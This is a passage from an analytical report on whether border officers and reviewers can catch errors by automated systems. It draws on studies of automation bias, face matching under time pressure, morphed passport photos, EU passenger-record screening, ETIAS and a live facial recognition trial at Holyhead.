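A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the advice completely. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 0.5. If the true figure is 18%, her first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line and her final one is on the wrong side. She made a commission error even though she moved only halfway to the AI's figure. With a weight of 0.2, she would have ended at 24% and stayed on the correct side.

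Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance moved from the first estimate by that distance plus the distance left to the advice. In the example this gives 10/(10 + 10), again 0.5. But the variant doesn't account for the direction of the change. If the pathologist had distrusted the AI and lowered her estimate to 10%, the usual formula would give −0.5, while the variant would give 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25, as though she had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice.

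On this variant, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference and the study's best evidence that time pressure matters. But some of the increase could be drift rather than reliance on the AI. The first and final estimates were at least two weeks apart, and people who judge the same image twice rarely give the same number. The variant counts any change as partial reliance, and hurried estimates probably drift more. No group repeated the task without AI to show how much estimates drift on their own.

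A separate analysis that did account for direction found a similar pattern. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the pathologist's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Noisier first estimates could have contributed to this result too. The countdown most likely made the experts rely somewhat more on the AI, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

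Participants who were more experienced, or who had felt confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. This protects them from bad advice but can lead them to ignore good advice. Rosbach and colleagues caution that a countdown on each image is unlike ordinary pressure in a pathology department, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

### Whether the advice comes before or after a first judgement

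The clearest evidence that people under time pressure accept more bad advice comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Online volunteers played a game in which they used a list of symptoms and a set of rules for each sick alien to work out the best medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of inferior and wrong recommendations that people followed. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer.

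Two on-screen clocks created the time pressure. One counted down the session, and the other showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which people could exceed. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with clocks and blocks without. Among those who saw the advice straight away, over-reliance was 0.51 without clocks and 0.56 with them, a difference that was not significant. But people who had worked with the clocks kept hurrying in later blocks without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If border officers do the same, they may not return to careful checking when a busy hour is followed by a quiet one.

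In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with a clock throughout or without one. Among those who saw the advice straight away, over-reliance was 0.41 without a clock and 0.59 with one, a significant increase. Among those who answered first, it was 0.36 without a clock and 0.44 with one, an increase Swaroop and colleagues describe as marginal. The participants were lay people solving puzzles, and half of the recommendations counted as "bad" were medicines that would have worked, which makes them easier to accept than a plain mistake. Still, the larger increase among people who saw the advice first is consistent with anchoring.

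Two other experiments had seemingly contradictory results because they showed participants the AI's answer at different times. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, participants saw an AI's prediction of how well students would perform before making their own. With more time, they were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. Those who had more time for the final decision followed the AI more.

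*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that anchoring may explain both results. Extra time helped people move away from whatever came first, which was the AI's prediction in one experiment and their own answer in the other. If this is right, time pressure has no single effect on reliance. Hurrying an officer who sees "match" before looking at the traveller should increase over-reliance, while hurrying one who has already formed a view should make the officer more likely to stick to it, whether it is right or wrong.

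The effect of time pressure also depends on which stage is shortened. Cao and colleagues varied the time for looking at the problem separately from the time for reconsidering after the advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, less time to look did not consistently increase reliance, whereas less time to reconsider usually reduced it. The face experiment shortened only the time to look, and the rate at which people gave way stayed at about half. The pathologists' reliance rose under time pressure, but their situation was closer to seeing the advice first, because the countdown ran with the AI's figure already on the screen and they had made their own first estimate two weeks earlier.

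#### Trauma clinicians who had already decided

Mastrianni and colleagues studied 35 clinicians who treat severe injuries, 20 from surgery and the rest from emergency medicine and critical care. The clinicians listened to 12 simulated cases of injured children, each about a minute and a half long, and had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display summarised the information as it came in, and in others it also gave recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong. Everyone worked against a time limit, so the experiment shows how experts use advice when time is short, but not what effect the time pressure had.

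In 134 of the 408 decisions where a recommendation was due, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Clinicians who had answered but stayed to see the recommendation seldom changed their minds. They abandoned only 2 of 31 correct answers after seeing a wrong recommendation, and corrected only 15 of 66 wrong answers after seeing a correct one. When a wrong recommendation appeared before the clinician had answered, the clinician followed it in 6 of 12 cases.

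These numbers are small, but they are consistent with clinicians anchoring on their own judgement. Because the clinicians had already committed to a decision, they were unlikely to make commission errors, but they also benefited little from the AI when it was right. They made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendations together than with no AI. Since a third of the recommendations arrived too late to matter, it is hard to say how much of this gain came from the recommendations and how much from the summary, which brought no significant improvement on its own.

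### When hurried people don't lean on the machine

Older research on automated aids is also divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephen Rice and colleagues as evidence that people rely more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey as evidence that they rely on it less.

The luggage experiment may help explain the disagreement. Its participants were right 90.4% of the time with 10 seconds per bag and 83.7% with 5, and an automated aid did not significantly change the size of that drop. Rieger and colleagues therefore found no sign that hurried people depended on the aid more. They point out that the earlier studies by Rice's group set much shorter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the machine because they had hardly seen the image.

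The aid's accuracy may matter even more. In the luggage experiment, the aid was right 85% of the time, while people working without it were right 88.3% of the time, so they had no good reason to rely on it, whether or not they were rushed. Adding the aid lowered their accuracy to 86.3%. The experiment also provides little evidence about omission errors under time pressure, because the aid missed only two weapons in the 120 images each person judged with its help.

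Findings conflict partly because researchers measure reliance differently. They may measure how often people change an answer, how far people move an estimate, how many bad recommendations people follow or how little of an image people search. Hua and colleagues mention an experiment with medical X-rays in which people searched less when they had both an aid and a tight time limit, which Hua and colleagues interpret as greater reliance. But in the luggage experiment, hurried people searched safe bags less even without an aid. Less searching therefore shows greater reliance only if the aid reduces searching more when people are hurried than when they are not.

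### Better average accuracy, fewer errors caught

Following the machine more can be sensible under a deadline. In the formula above, the benefit of deferring to the machine depends on *a* − *p*, the gap between the machine's accuracy and the person's. Time pressure lowers *p* but does not change *a*, so the gap grows.

In the second experiment with the alien puzzles, people without any AI scored 0.66 without time pressure and 0.51 with it, on a scale where an inferior medicine earned half a point. The AI alone scored 0.70 in both conditions. Time pressure therefore widened the AI's lead over unaided people from 0.04 to 0.19, so people had much more to gain from following it. Participants who saw the AI's advice straight away cut their average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41 under time pressure, and their score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Their over-reliance on the AI rose sharply,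 but their scores alone would barely have revealed it.

When people rely more on a machine, their average accuracy can rise while they catch fewer of its errors. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of faces, a machine is right on 923, and officers' own first answers are right on 650, including 35 of the machine's 77 errors. If the officers accept the machine's answer in half of all disagreements, their final accuracy is about 79% and they catch 17 of its errors. If a long queue leads them to accept it in 70% of disagreements, their accuracy rises to about 84%, but they catch only 10 errors. If they always accepted it, they would be right 92.3% of the time and catch none.

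## Can a border officer catch a wrong face match?

To correct a wrong "match", an officer has to see that the traveller is not the person in the passport photo. This is much harder than recognising a friend, and in one set of tests passport staff with years of practice did it no better than the general public. Good software makes far fewer mistakes than people do, so an officer who disagrees with it will usually be wrong. But when the software accepts an impostor, the officer may be the only remaining safeguard.

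### From two photographs to one word

Modern face recognition software reduces each face to a long list of numbers. Its developers train it to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and different lists for photographs of different people. The similarity score measures how close two lists are. *Face matching in a long task* (Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues, 2015) points out that the system needs a threshold for accepting a match, because even two genuine photographs of the same traveller never look exactly alike.

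This allows two errors. In a false match, an impostor scores above the threshold. In a false non-match, an honest traveller scores below it, perhaps because of a new beard or bad lighting. Raising the threshold stops more impostors but also more honest travellers. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* describes a commercial product that, at a threshold of 36, wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people. It would label a traveller who scored 35 a "no match" and one who scored 37 a "match", although the evidence about them is nearly the same.

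The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public test of face recognition software, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. One part compares visa application photographs with live pictures from the border. According to ROC (2025), an American vendor, NIST sets the false match rate at one in a million for this comparison and ranks algorithms by how often they reject two pictures of the same person.

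Leading products wrongly reject very few genuine travellers. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* puts the company's false non-match rate below 0.65% for every demographic group in NIST's results of June 2023, at a false match rate of one in 100,000. The vendor chose to publish that figure, and it is more than three years old, so it indicates what a good product could do then, not what the best products can do now. Products also differ widely. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that a new algorithm from the identity company Entrust ranked 178th on the visa test in NIST's update of 23 January 2026, while its predecessor ranked 289th. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks how both error rates vary with age, sex and race, since a good average can hide worse results for some travellers.

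A false match rate depends on which pairs of different people the testers compare. A real impostor will look for a passport whose photograph resembles them, so a rate of one in a million doesn't mean that one impostor in a million gets through.

Face-matching software can also perform worse at working gates than in benchmarks. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites Frontex's 2015 projection that e-gates would accept 0.1% of impostors and reject 5% to 10% of honest travellers. It adds that British gates reportedly rejected many honest travellers and accepted some obvious mismatches, including men with women's passports. Software has improved since then, but an agency still needs error rates measured at its own gates, with its own cameras and threshold.

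### Passport staff without a machine

The best evidence on how accurately trained staff compare faces comes from *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), which tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office during a normal working day. These officers issue passports rather than guard the border, but they routinely check people against photographs.

Students walked up to the officers' desks with numbered cards. The officer typed in the number, and a laptop displayed a photograph for 10 seconds. About half the time, the photograph showed someone else. The students couldn't see the screen and didn't know which photograph was on it, so their behaviour couldn't reveal whether it matched. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones.

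A real impostor could be harder to spot. The photographs in the test were only a few days old, and the researchers picked each false one from a group of just 17 students of the same sex, who looked quite different from one another. Passport photographs can be up to ten years old, and impostors can choose whom to imitate.

Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests, although the officers in the study averaged more than eight years in the job. On a standard test with pairs of photographs, officers scored 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general population. The differences between individual officers were much larger. Some made no mistakes, and others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would earn 50%.

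Two years later, White and colleagues gave 27 officers and 38 students a test with older photographs, including official identity photographs. The two groups together recognised only 70.9% of the genuine pairs but rejected 89.4% of the false ones. Faces change after a photograph is taken, so an officer who compares them carefully may suspect many honest travellers.

### Deadlines and the drift towards "match"

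In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) let students take longer over one pair of faces if they made up the time on others, as an officer with a queue can. A row of figures on the screen represented the queue, and a dial showed whether the student was on course to finish the block in time.

Tighter deadlines reduced accuracy only slightly until people had just 1 second per pair. When the average time allowed per pair shrank from 10 seconds to 2 over the session, accuracy fell from 87% to 84%. In a second experiment, accuracy was 85% with either 4 or 2 seconds per pair and about 75% with 1 second. However, the photographs were clear and recent, and half the pairs showed different people.

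Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, made the task more realistic by pairing good portraits with student identity photographs that were at least three months older, and by showing different people in only 15 of the 200 pairs. A target of 4 seconds per pair raised the error rate by 5 to 7 percentage points compared with a longer one. Students given 8 seconds per pair used only about 3 on average, which suggests that they did not realise how difficult the task was.

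The larger effect was that students increasingly answered "match" as the session went on. In the first of the two 2017 experiments, they correctly rejected 74% of impostors in the first block of 40 pairs but only 53% in the fifth. They also accepted more of the genuine pairs, up from 66% to 81%.

Psychologists describe such a pattern with two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells the two kinds of pair apart, and bias measures which answer they lean towards. If *M* is the share of genuine pairs a person accepts and *N* is the share of impostor pairs they reject, then

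sensitivity = z(M) + z(N)

bias = ½ [z(N) − z(M)]

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A negative bias means a leaning towards "match". Putting in the average rates gives a sensitivity of about 1.06 in the first block and 0.95 in the last, which is nearly the same. The bias goes from 0.12 to −0.40. So the students could still tell the faces apart about as well as before, but they had become much readier to say "match".

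The students knew that impostors would be in the minority, which could explain part of the drift but not all of it, because Bindemann and colleagues found the same drift when half the pairs were impostors. The shift in bias also appeared in the second 2017 experiment, although the fall in the share of impostors caught there, from 63% to 54%, was not statistically significant. At 3 seconds a pair, 200 pairs take little more than ten minutes, whereas an officer's shift lasts for hours. *Face matching in a long task* found that rest breaks and a change of room did not prevent the decline.

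### Morphed photographs

A morph is a digital blend of two people's faces that resembles both of them. Many countries let applicants supply their own passport photograph, so one person can apply with a morph and receive a genuine passport that a second person can also use. The document passes every security check because it is real, and the software is likely to report a "match" because the photograph partly shows the traveller.

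*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* describes a test of whether people can spot morphs when they have a live image for comparison. Of the 572 participants, 469 worked in identity checking or related jobs in more than 40 countries and 103 were students. The researchers blended photos of pairs of people of similar age, sex and skin colour, then retouched the images by hand to remove telltale marks such as double outlines around the iris. They confirmed with commercial face recognition software that the morphs scored highly against pictures from a real e-gate.

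Participants judged 400 pairs of pictures, each made up of a trusted live capture and a photograph that was either genuine or a morph. Accuracy was the average of the share of genuine photographs accepted and the share of morphs caught, so guessing would score 50%. The 30 border guards scored 64.7%. The guards who took a test with only the suspect photograph to look at, as when an official handles a passport application, scored 55.2%.

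The paper lists the same two scores for the guards and for people in "other" jobs, which looks like a copying mistake. The overall averages suggest that the scores belong to the guards. If they belonged to the other group, the averages would imply that the guards scored about 52% with the live image and 71% without it, but the paper reports that guards did worse without it.

Specialists in comparing faces did best, at 72.6%, and the students scored 56.9%. Individual professionals scored from about 20% to 99.5%. Professionals missed between 35% and 39% of the morphs, depending on how the researchers had prepared the images. Unlike an officer with a queue, these people knew that they were looking for morphs, could enlarge the pictures and had no time limit. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, 28 people who knew nothing about morphing accepted 68% of evenly blended morphs as the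 same person.

The researchers also tested two morph-detection programs on the same kind of pairs. One caught every morph and wrongly flagged about 4% to 6% of genuine photographs. The other flagged every photograph, whether morphed or genuine. At the error rate in the test, even the better program would stop at least 4,000 of every 100,000 honest travellers.

### How a label changes the judgement

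In 2018, Fysh and Bindemann added a machine's answer to the face-comparison task, in three experiments with 30 students each. Every pair of faces came with a green "same", a red "different" or a yellow "unresolved" label. As in their earlier work, impostors were rare, at 15 of 210 pairs. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels. The students couldn't entirely do so. They correctly rejected 69% of impostors with a "different" label and 61% of those with a "same" label. In the second experiment, the instruction was to check each pair carefully because some labels would be wrong, which is closer to what a border agency would ask of its officers. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* gives these results for the second experiment:

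| Label | Genuine pairs accepted | Impostors rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | 70% |
| "Unresolved" | 74% | 69% |
| Wrong | 66% | 48% |

Compared with no label, a wrong "same" label lowered impostor detection by 21 percentage points, while a correct "different" label raised it by only 1 point, which is no real difference. For genuine pairs, a correct label raised acceptance by 11 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.

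A wrong "same" label admits an impostor, while a wrong "different" label only delays an honest traveller, so the case for overriding each label has to be judged separately. In each block of 70 pairs, 40 had a "same" label, and only one of these showed an impostor. At the rates in the table, students overriding "same" labels would turn away about 12 honest people for every impostor they caught. Another 16 pairs had a "different" label, which was wrong for 13 of them. Students overriding "different" labels would clear between 9 and 10 honest people for every impostor they released. An agency that considers one admitted impostor as bad as 20 needless delays should therefore want these students to question "same" labels but accept "different" ones.

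Across all pairs with a definite label, the students were right about 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the machine's labels. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because an airport would not keep using a face matcher that got one in four verdicts wrong.

The third experiment tried to create the trust that officers might have in a better machine. The first two blocks had no wrong labels, and in the first block the students also received feedback after every answer. When wrong labels appeared in the last block, accuracy was 25 points lower on genuine pairs with a wrong label than on those with a right one, and 39 points lower on impostor pairs. The 39-point figure is less reliable because each student saw only one impostor pair with a wrong label in that block, giving 30 judgements in total. There is firmer evidence that wrong labels of both kinds together reduced accuracy significantly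 more than in the first experiment.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard and colleagues, 2020) studied the same influence, which its subtitle describes as a cognitive bias. Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock tested people with simulated software that was much more accurate than these labels. A later study, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, reports that people helped by the software did worse than the software alone, because they overturned its correct answers and failed to catch its errors. It also found that people who trusted automation more gained more from the software. But when software is accurate, people's average accuracy can rise even as they catch fewer of its errors.

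In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used the output of a real, highly accurate system instead of simulated labels. Only 10% of the pairs were mismatches, and the faces reflected London's ethnic mix. The system made no mistakes on these faces, and no participant was as accurate. Participants who saw only the system's verdict were as accurate as those who saw its similarity score, but they were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Because the system was always right, the experiment can't show how many of its errors people would have caught. In a more recent face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, the system did make errors, and people were still consistently less accurate than it was.

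### One hundred thousand travellers

The experiments contain far more impostors than any airport is likely to see. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 travellers are impostors. This number is invented, because nobody knows the real one, and Fysh and Bindemann mention inadequate records of arrivals as one reason. Suppose also that the software flags 95% of impostors and wrongly rejects 1% of honest travellers. Then

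false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

share of alerts that are real = 9.5 / 1,009.4 ≈ 0.9%

Officers need about 11 hours to check the 1,009 alerts at 40 seconds each, and one alert in 106 involves a real impostor. An officer who dismissed every alert without looking would therefore be right more than 99% of the time.

If officers checking the alerts performed as the Sydney passport staff did without a machine, they would clear about 940 of the 1,000 honest travellers and send 60 for a longer check. They would also let through 14% of the flagged impostors, or 1.3 of the 9.5. The software missed only 0.5, so the human check would let in more than twice as many impostors as the software did. The check may still be worth having because it spares 940 people a long delay, but its benefit is convenience for honest travellers rather than security. Officers could well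 miss a larger share of impostors than the Sydney staff did, because about half the photographs in Sydney were false, while officers who see one impostor in 106 alerts have much more reason to expect an innocent explanation.

The system labels the remaining 0.5 impostors, or one for every 200,000 travellers, a "match", along with about 99,000 honest travellers. To find these impostors, officers would have to compare every face, which would take 137 hours at 5 seconds per comparison. With the Sydney error rates, they would catch 86% of the impostors but also challenge 6% of the honest travellers (nearly 6,000 people), or about 14,000 honest travellers for each additional impostor caught. If the word "match" influenced the officers as it did the students, they would catch fewer impostors.

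### How far the results carry over to a booth

None of these studies measured how many wrong matches officers catch at a working border post. In 2018, Fysh and Bindemann wrote that the accuracy of officers and e-gates working together was unknown. The later experiments above took place away from the border, and most of them tested students or members of the public.

That may matter less than it seems for ordinary face comparison, since the Sydney officers did no better than the general population on the standard test. Seeing the person live doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Those officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs even though the person was in front of them, and White and colleagues cite earlier research in which matching a live person to a photograph was no easier than matching two photographs. But face comparison specialists did have an advantage in the morph study,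 which shows that results from students shouldn't be applied to every kind of expert.

An officer at a booth also has evidence that the experiments deliberately excluded. The students in Sydney did not know when they were impostors, but a real impostor knows and may be nervous or fail to answer a simple question about the passport. An officer can also ask the traveller to take off glasses or turn towards the light. Officers could therefore catch a larger share of impostors at a booth than in a laboratory, particularly if they have time to talk to the traveller.

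The task is also harder at a border booth than in these experiments for other reasons. The officer has to check the document and the databases as well as the face. In an earlier experiment described by Bindemann and colleagues, people had either 6 or 15 seconds per pair of faces. The shorter limit worsened performance only when they also had to check details such as age, height or postcode. Impostors are also much rarer at a border than in any of these experiments, and an officer may work for years without knowingly meeting one whom the software has accepted.

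The direction of the label effect is more likely to apply to border officers than its size. The effect appeared both when students tried to ignore the labels and when they tried to check them. But the drop from 70% to 48% occurred with labels that were often wrong, so officers using far more reliable software might catch a smaller share of its false matches than the students did.

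## Can an officer question a risk alert about a traveller?

An officer who doubts a face match can look at the traveller again, but a risk alert gives the officer much less to check. A system might recommend a closer check because a passenger paid in cash, booked the day before and flew on a route that drug couriers use. The officer can't test that reasoning by looking at the passenger's face or passport, and may not know which of these details triggered the alert.

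A watchlist match is somewhat easier to question than a risk score. A date of birth can show that the traveller only shares a name with a wanted person, although checking whether that person still belongs on the list requires a file held in another office. Even a thorough search of the traveller's luggage reveals little about whether a risk score was right. If the crime is rare, most people with a high score will be innocent, so finding nothing doesn't show that the score was wrong.

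### Passenger records

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which includes the itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a passenger information unit in the member state concerned for every flight into or out of the EU. The unit searches them for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

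In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice of the EU set out how this screening must work. Before the flight is due to arrive or depart, software compares every record with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria the unit has fixed in advance. A member of the unit must then review each positive result, called a "hit", individually and by non-automated means, and may pass it to the police or another authority only if there are grounds for reasonable suspicion. That authority may not take a decision that significantly affects the traveller based on the automated result alone. If the automated result and the human review differ, the authority must give preference to the review.

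The Court insisted on individual review because the software is often wrong. It cited a European Commission working document, which reported that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers found the automated result wrong for at least five out of six people identified.

Officials who reject five hits in six are clearly reviewing them. But they have advantages that an officer at a booth lacks. They work before the passenger reaches the border, with no queue in front of them, and a hit has no effect until one of them confirms it. The figure doesn't show which of these conditions matters most, but it does show that people can reject a machine's alerts in large numbers when their working conditions allow it.

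The rejection rate doesn't show whether reviewers reject the right hits. For example, two units might each receive 600 hits, of which 100 concern real criminals. Reviewers in the first unit judge every case correctly, rejecting 500 hits and passing on the 100 criminals. Reviewers in the second unit reject 500 hits at random, so only about 17 of the 100 they pass on are criminals, and they wrongly reject the other 83. Both units would report the same rejection rate, and their records wouldn't reveal the difference because the only evidence that a hit was wrong is the reviewer's own verdict.

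The figure also leaves out everyone the software never flagged. A smuggler with an ordinary-looking booking produces no hit, so no official reviews the record. In the terms of the break-even test, the Court's figure is an override rate for alarms. It is not enough to calculate either the catch rate or the wrongful override rate.

*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi, goes further and argues that five wrong identifications in six should be ample evidence that the automated analysis is unsuitable for its purpose. Governments defend the screening as a way to find suspects whom the police did not already know about. The error figure alone can't settle this disagreement. If one passenger in 1,000 deserved a closer look, and one hit in six concerned such a passenger, reviewers would find these passengers about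 167 times as often among the hits as among records picked at random. Whether that is worth the intrusion depends on what came of the hits that survived review, which the Court's figure doesn't cover. For at least five in six of the people flagged, an official has examined their travel data for no good reason, and the Court considered the whole scheme a serious interference with privacy.

#### What the reviewer has to be able to see

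The judgment also requires member states to give reviewers objective criteria for deciding whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime. The units need enough staff and equipment to do this work. The preset criteria must take account of circumstances in a traveller's favour as well as those against. Units must document their reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful.

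The Court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review, because individual review may become pointless if nobody can understand why a program produced a hit. A reviewer who sees only that a model rated a passenger as suspicious has nothing specific to disprove, whereas one who knows that the hit came from a matching surname can check whether the date of birth differs.

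A colleague has already reviewed and endorsed a confirmed match by the time it reaches an officer at the airport. That should make the match more reliable, but it also gives the officer a reason not to check it closely. The officer probably knows less about the case than the reviewer did and has less time.

The traveller could in principle provide another check by contesting the match, but only if they know about it. The Court held that people must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, though not necessarily learn the criteria themselves, so they can decide whether to go to court. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, reads this as implying that authorities must notify people about confirmed matches, which the directive and most national laws did not expressly require.

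### ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visitors who don't need a visa before they set off. It has not started, so nobody can yet know how often its reviewers will reject a hit. Donmez (2026), in *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain*, reported another postponement in August 2026. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has since told member states to expect a launch in 2027, according to the Serbian news report *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju* (Kurir). In November there was still no official date, although Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* cites a Polish newspaper's report that Warsaw expects the system between April and June 2027.

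Under the planned procedure, applicants will fill in an online form about their identity, passport, education, occupation and travel plans, and will have to declare criminal convictions and past trips to conflict zones. Software will compare the answers with European and international police and migration databases, an ETIAS watchlist and screening rules. These rules combine characteristics such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation to identify groups that the authorities associate with a risk. If the software finds no match, the applicant will receive an authorisation without anyone reading the form.

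The 2018 regulation that created ETIAS divides the manual review between two offices. Staff in a central unit at Frontex first check whether the hit concerns the applicant rather than, for instance, a namesake. If it does, or if they remain unsure, a national unit in one of the member states assesses the case and decides. That unit may not refuse someone merely because a screening rule produced a hit.

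These reviewers will have far more time than an officer at a booth. According to *ETIAS*, the Austrian tourist office's guide on austria.info, most applicants will get an answer within minutes and the rest within four days. The authorities can take up to 14 more days if they need further information, or up to 30 if they invite the applicant to an interview. There, the applicant can explain things the form doesn't cover, such as an innocent reason for a trip to a war zone.

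Some doubts will still reach the border, because the regulation lets a national unit grant an authorisation with a flag recommending a second-line check. The first officer will have little to question in such a flag and good reason to pass the traveller on, so any real scrutiny will happen at the second line.

### Faces against a watchlist at Holyhead

Live facial recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera against a watchlist of wanted people. In November 2025 the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, tried it at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries to Ireland. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports* reported before the trial that the watchlist could hold only people under a deportation order.

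The Home Office's *Immigration Enforcement Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), issued the following February, explains how the software triggers an alert. The software scores similarity much as passport software does, but compares each face in the live video with every photograph on the watchlist instead of a single passport photo. Any score above the threshold, which was 0.64 at Holyhead, triggers an alert.

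The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (February 2026) give three people a chance to stop a mistake after an alert. A police officer compares the two images. If they seem to match, an immigration officer reviews them too, and if that officer agrees, a colleague approaches the passenger to establish identity, nationality and legal status. The procedures state that an alert must never lead automatically to a stop. The first two officers examine the same pair of images, but the third person can collect evidence the software did not have, including documents and answers to questions.

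The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) reports that the cameras recorded 7,512 faces and produced two alerts. Both alerts were correct, officers acted on both, and one led to an arrest or another formal outcome. In one 11-minute session the cameras recorded 450 faces, or one every second and a half, which is too fast for any officer to compare each face unaided with the 4,867 people on the watchlist.

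The absence of false alerts is good evidence that the software's false alert rate is below the permitted maximum of one per 1,000 people. At that maximum rate, the trial would probably have produced seven or eight false alerts, and the chance of seeing none would have been well below 1%. But the trial did not test the human check, because the officers never had a wrong alert to reject.

A larger operation might produce many false alerts. At one false alert per 1,000 people, 100,000 passengers would produce 100. At the trial's rate of two correct alerts in 7,512 faces, there would also be about 27 correct ones, so nearly four alerts in five would be wrong. If the police officer and the immigration officer each made errors at the rate of the Sydney passport staff, and judged independently, only 2 of the 100 false alerts would lead to a stop. They would also dismiss about 3 of the 27 correct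 alerts. In practice, the second officer knows that the first saw a match, so their judgements are unlikely to be independent. People who resemble someone on a watchlist are also harder to tell apart than the students in Sydney were.

The Home Office publishes an unusually helpful table of results, which counts correct and incorrect alerts separately and shows how many of each led officers to intervene. Once there are enough false alerts, outsiders can estimate how many of them officers catch. It will be harder to establish how often officers dismiss correct alerts, because the table will count a correct alert as incorrect if the officer dismisses it without speaking to the passenger.

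The same table includes a second round at Holyhead in February 2026, with 2,752 faces and no alerts. Two of its rows nevertheless record an intervention and an arrest or other outcome. Officers may have stopped these people for other reasons, or the entries may be mistakes, but the table includes no explanation.

The Home Office's published table for Holyhead also doesn't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. The Home Office could measure this using a method described in its policy, in which staff members on a "blue watchlist" walk through the crowd and operators count how many of them the system recognises. Passenger-record screening has no equally simple test, because nobody can plant a realistic terrorist's record among the bookings.

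#### Beyond the port

Home Office guidance from October 2026 extends live facial recognition to transport hubs, travel routes and events. Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* reports that a person must still decide whether to stop anyone, that the threshold stays at 0.64 and that false alerts should generally affect no more than 0.1% of comparisons. Immigration officers may also supply watchlists for police systems. The February 2026 policy had already widened the watchlist to include people wanted for immigration-related crimes.

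The authorities present the technology as a precise way to find a small number of people who have no right to be in the country, with an officer in control of every stop. Phil Douglas, the head of Border Force, also said the trial showed that long waits at the border could be "considerably reduced", according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*. The published results include no waiting times, and Holyhead was a poor place to test that claim because Britain has no routine passport control for arrivals from Ireland.

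Campaigners object to the scanning itself, even when the alerts are accurate. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), which covers policing rather than the border, quotes a French gendarmerie colonel's description of a system in which identity checks "would be permanent and universal". Careful checking by an officer doesn't address this objection, because the camera has scanned everyone before the officer sees an alert. The Home Office's answer is to put up signs announcing the cameras and automatically delete the biometric data of people who trigger no alert.

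### The lie detector that officers could not check

An officer at Holyhead can at least compare two photographs, but iBorderCtrl offered officers a score they had no sound way to test. The EU funded this research project from 2016 to 2019, and it ran trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers would upload their documents at home and answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam recorded them. Software analysed small movements of the face for signs of lying, and the result fed into a risk assessment that an officer would see when the traveller arrived.

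In an early laboratory test with about 30 people, some of whom had been told to lie, the software was right about three times in four. If it were equally accurate with 1,000 real travellers, 10 of whom were lying, it would flag 7 or 8 of the liars and nearly 250 honest people, so about 3% of its alerts would be right. A reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 and said she had answered all 16 questions truthfully, but the software classed four of her answers as false.

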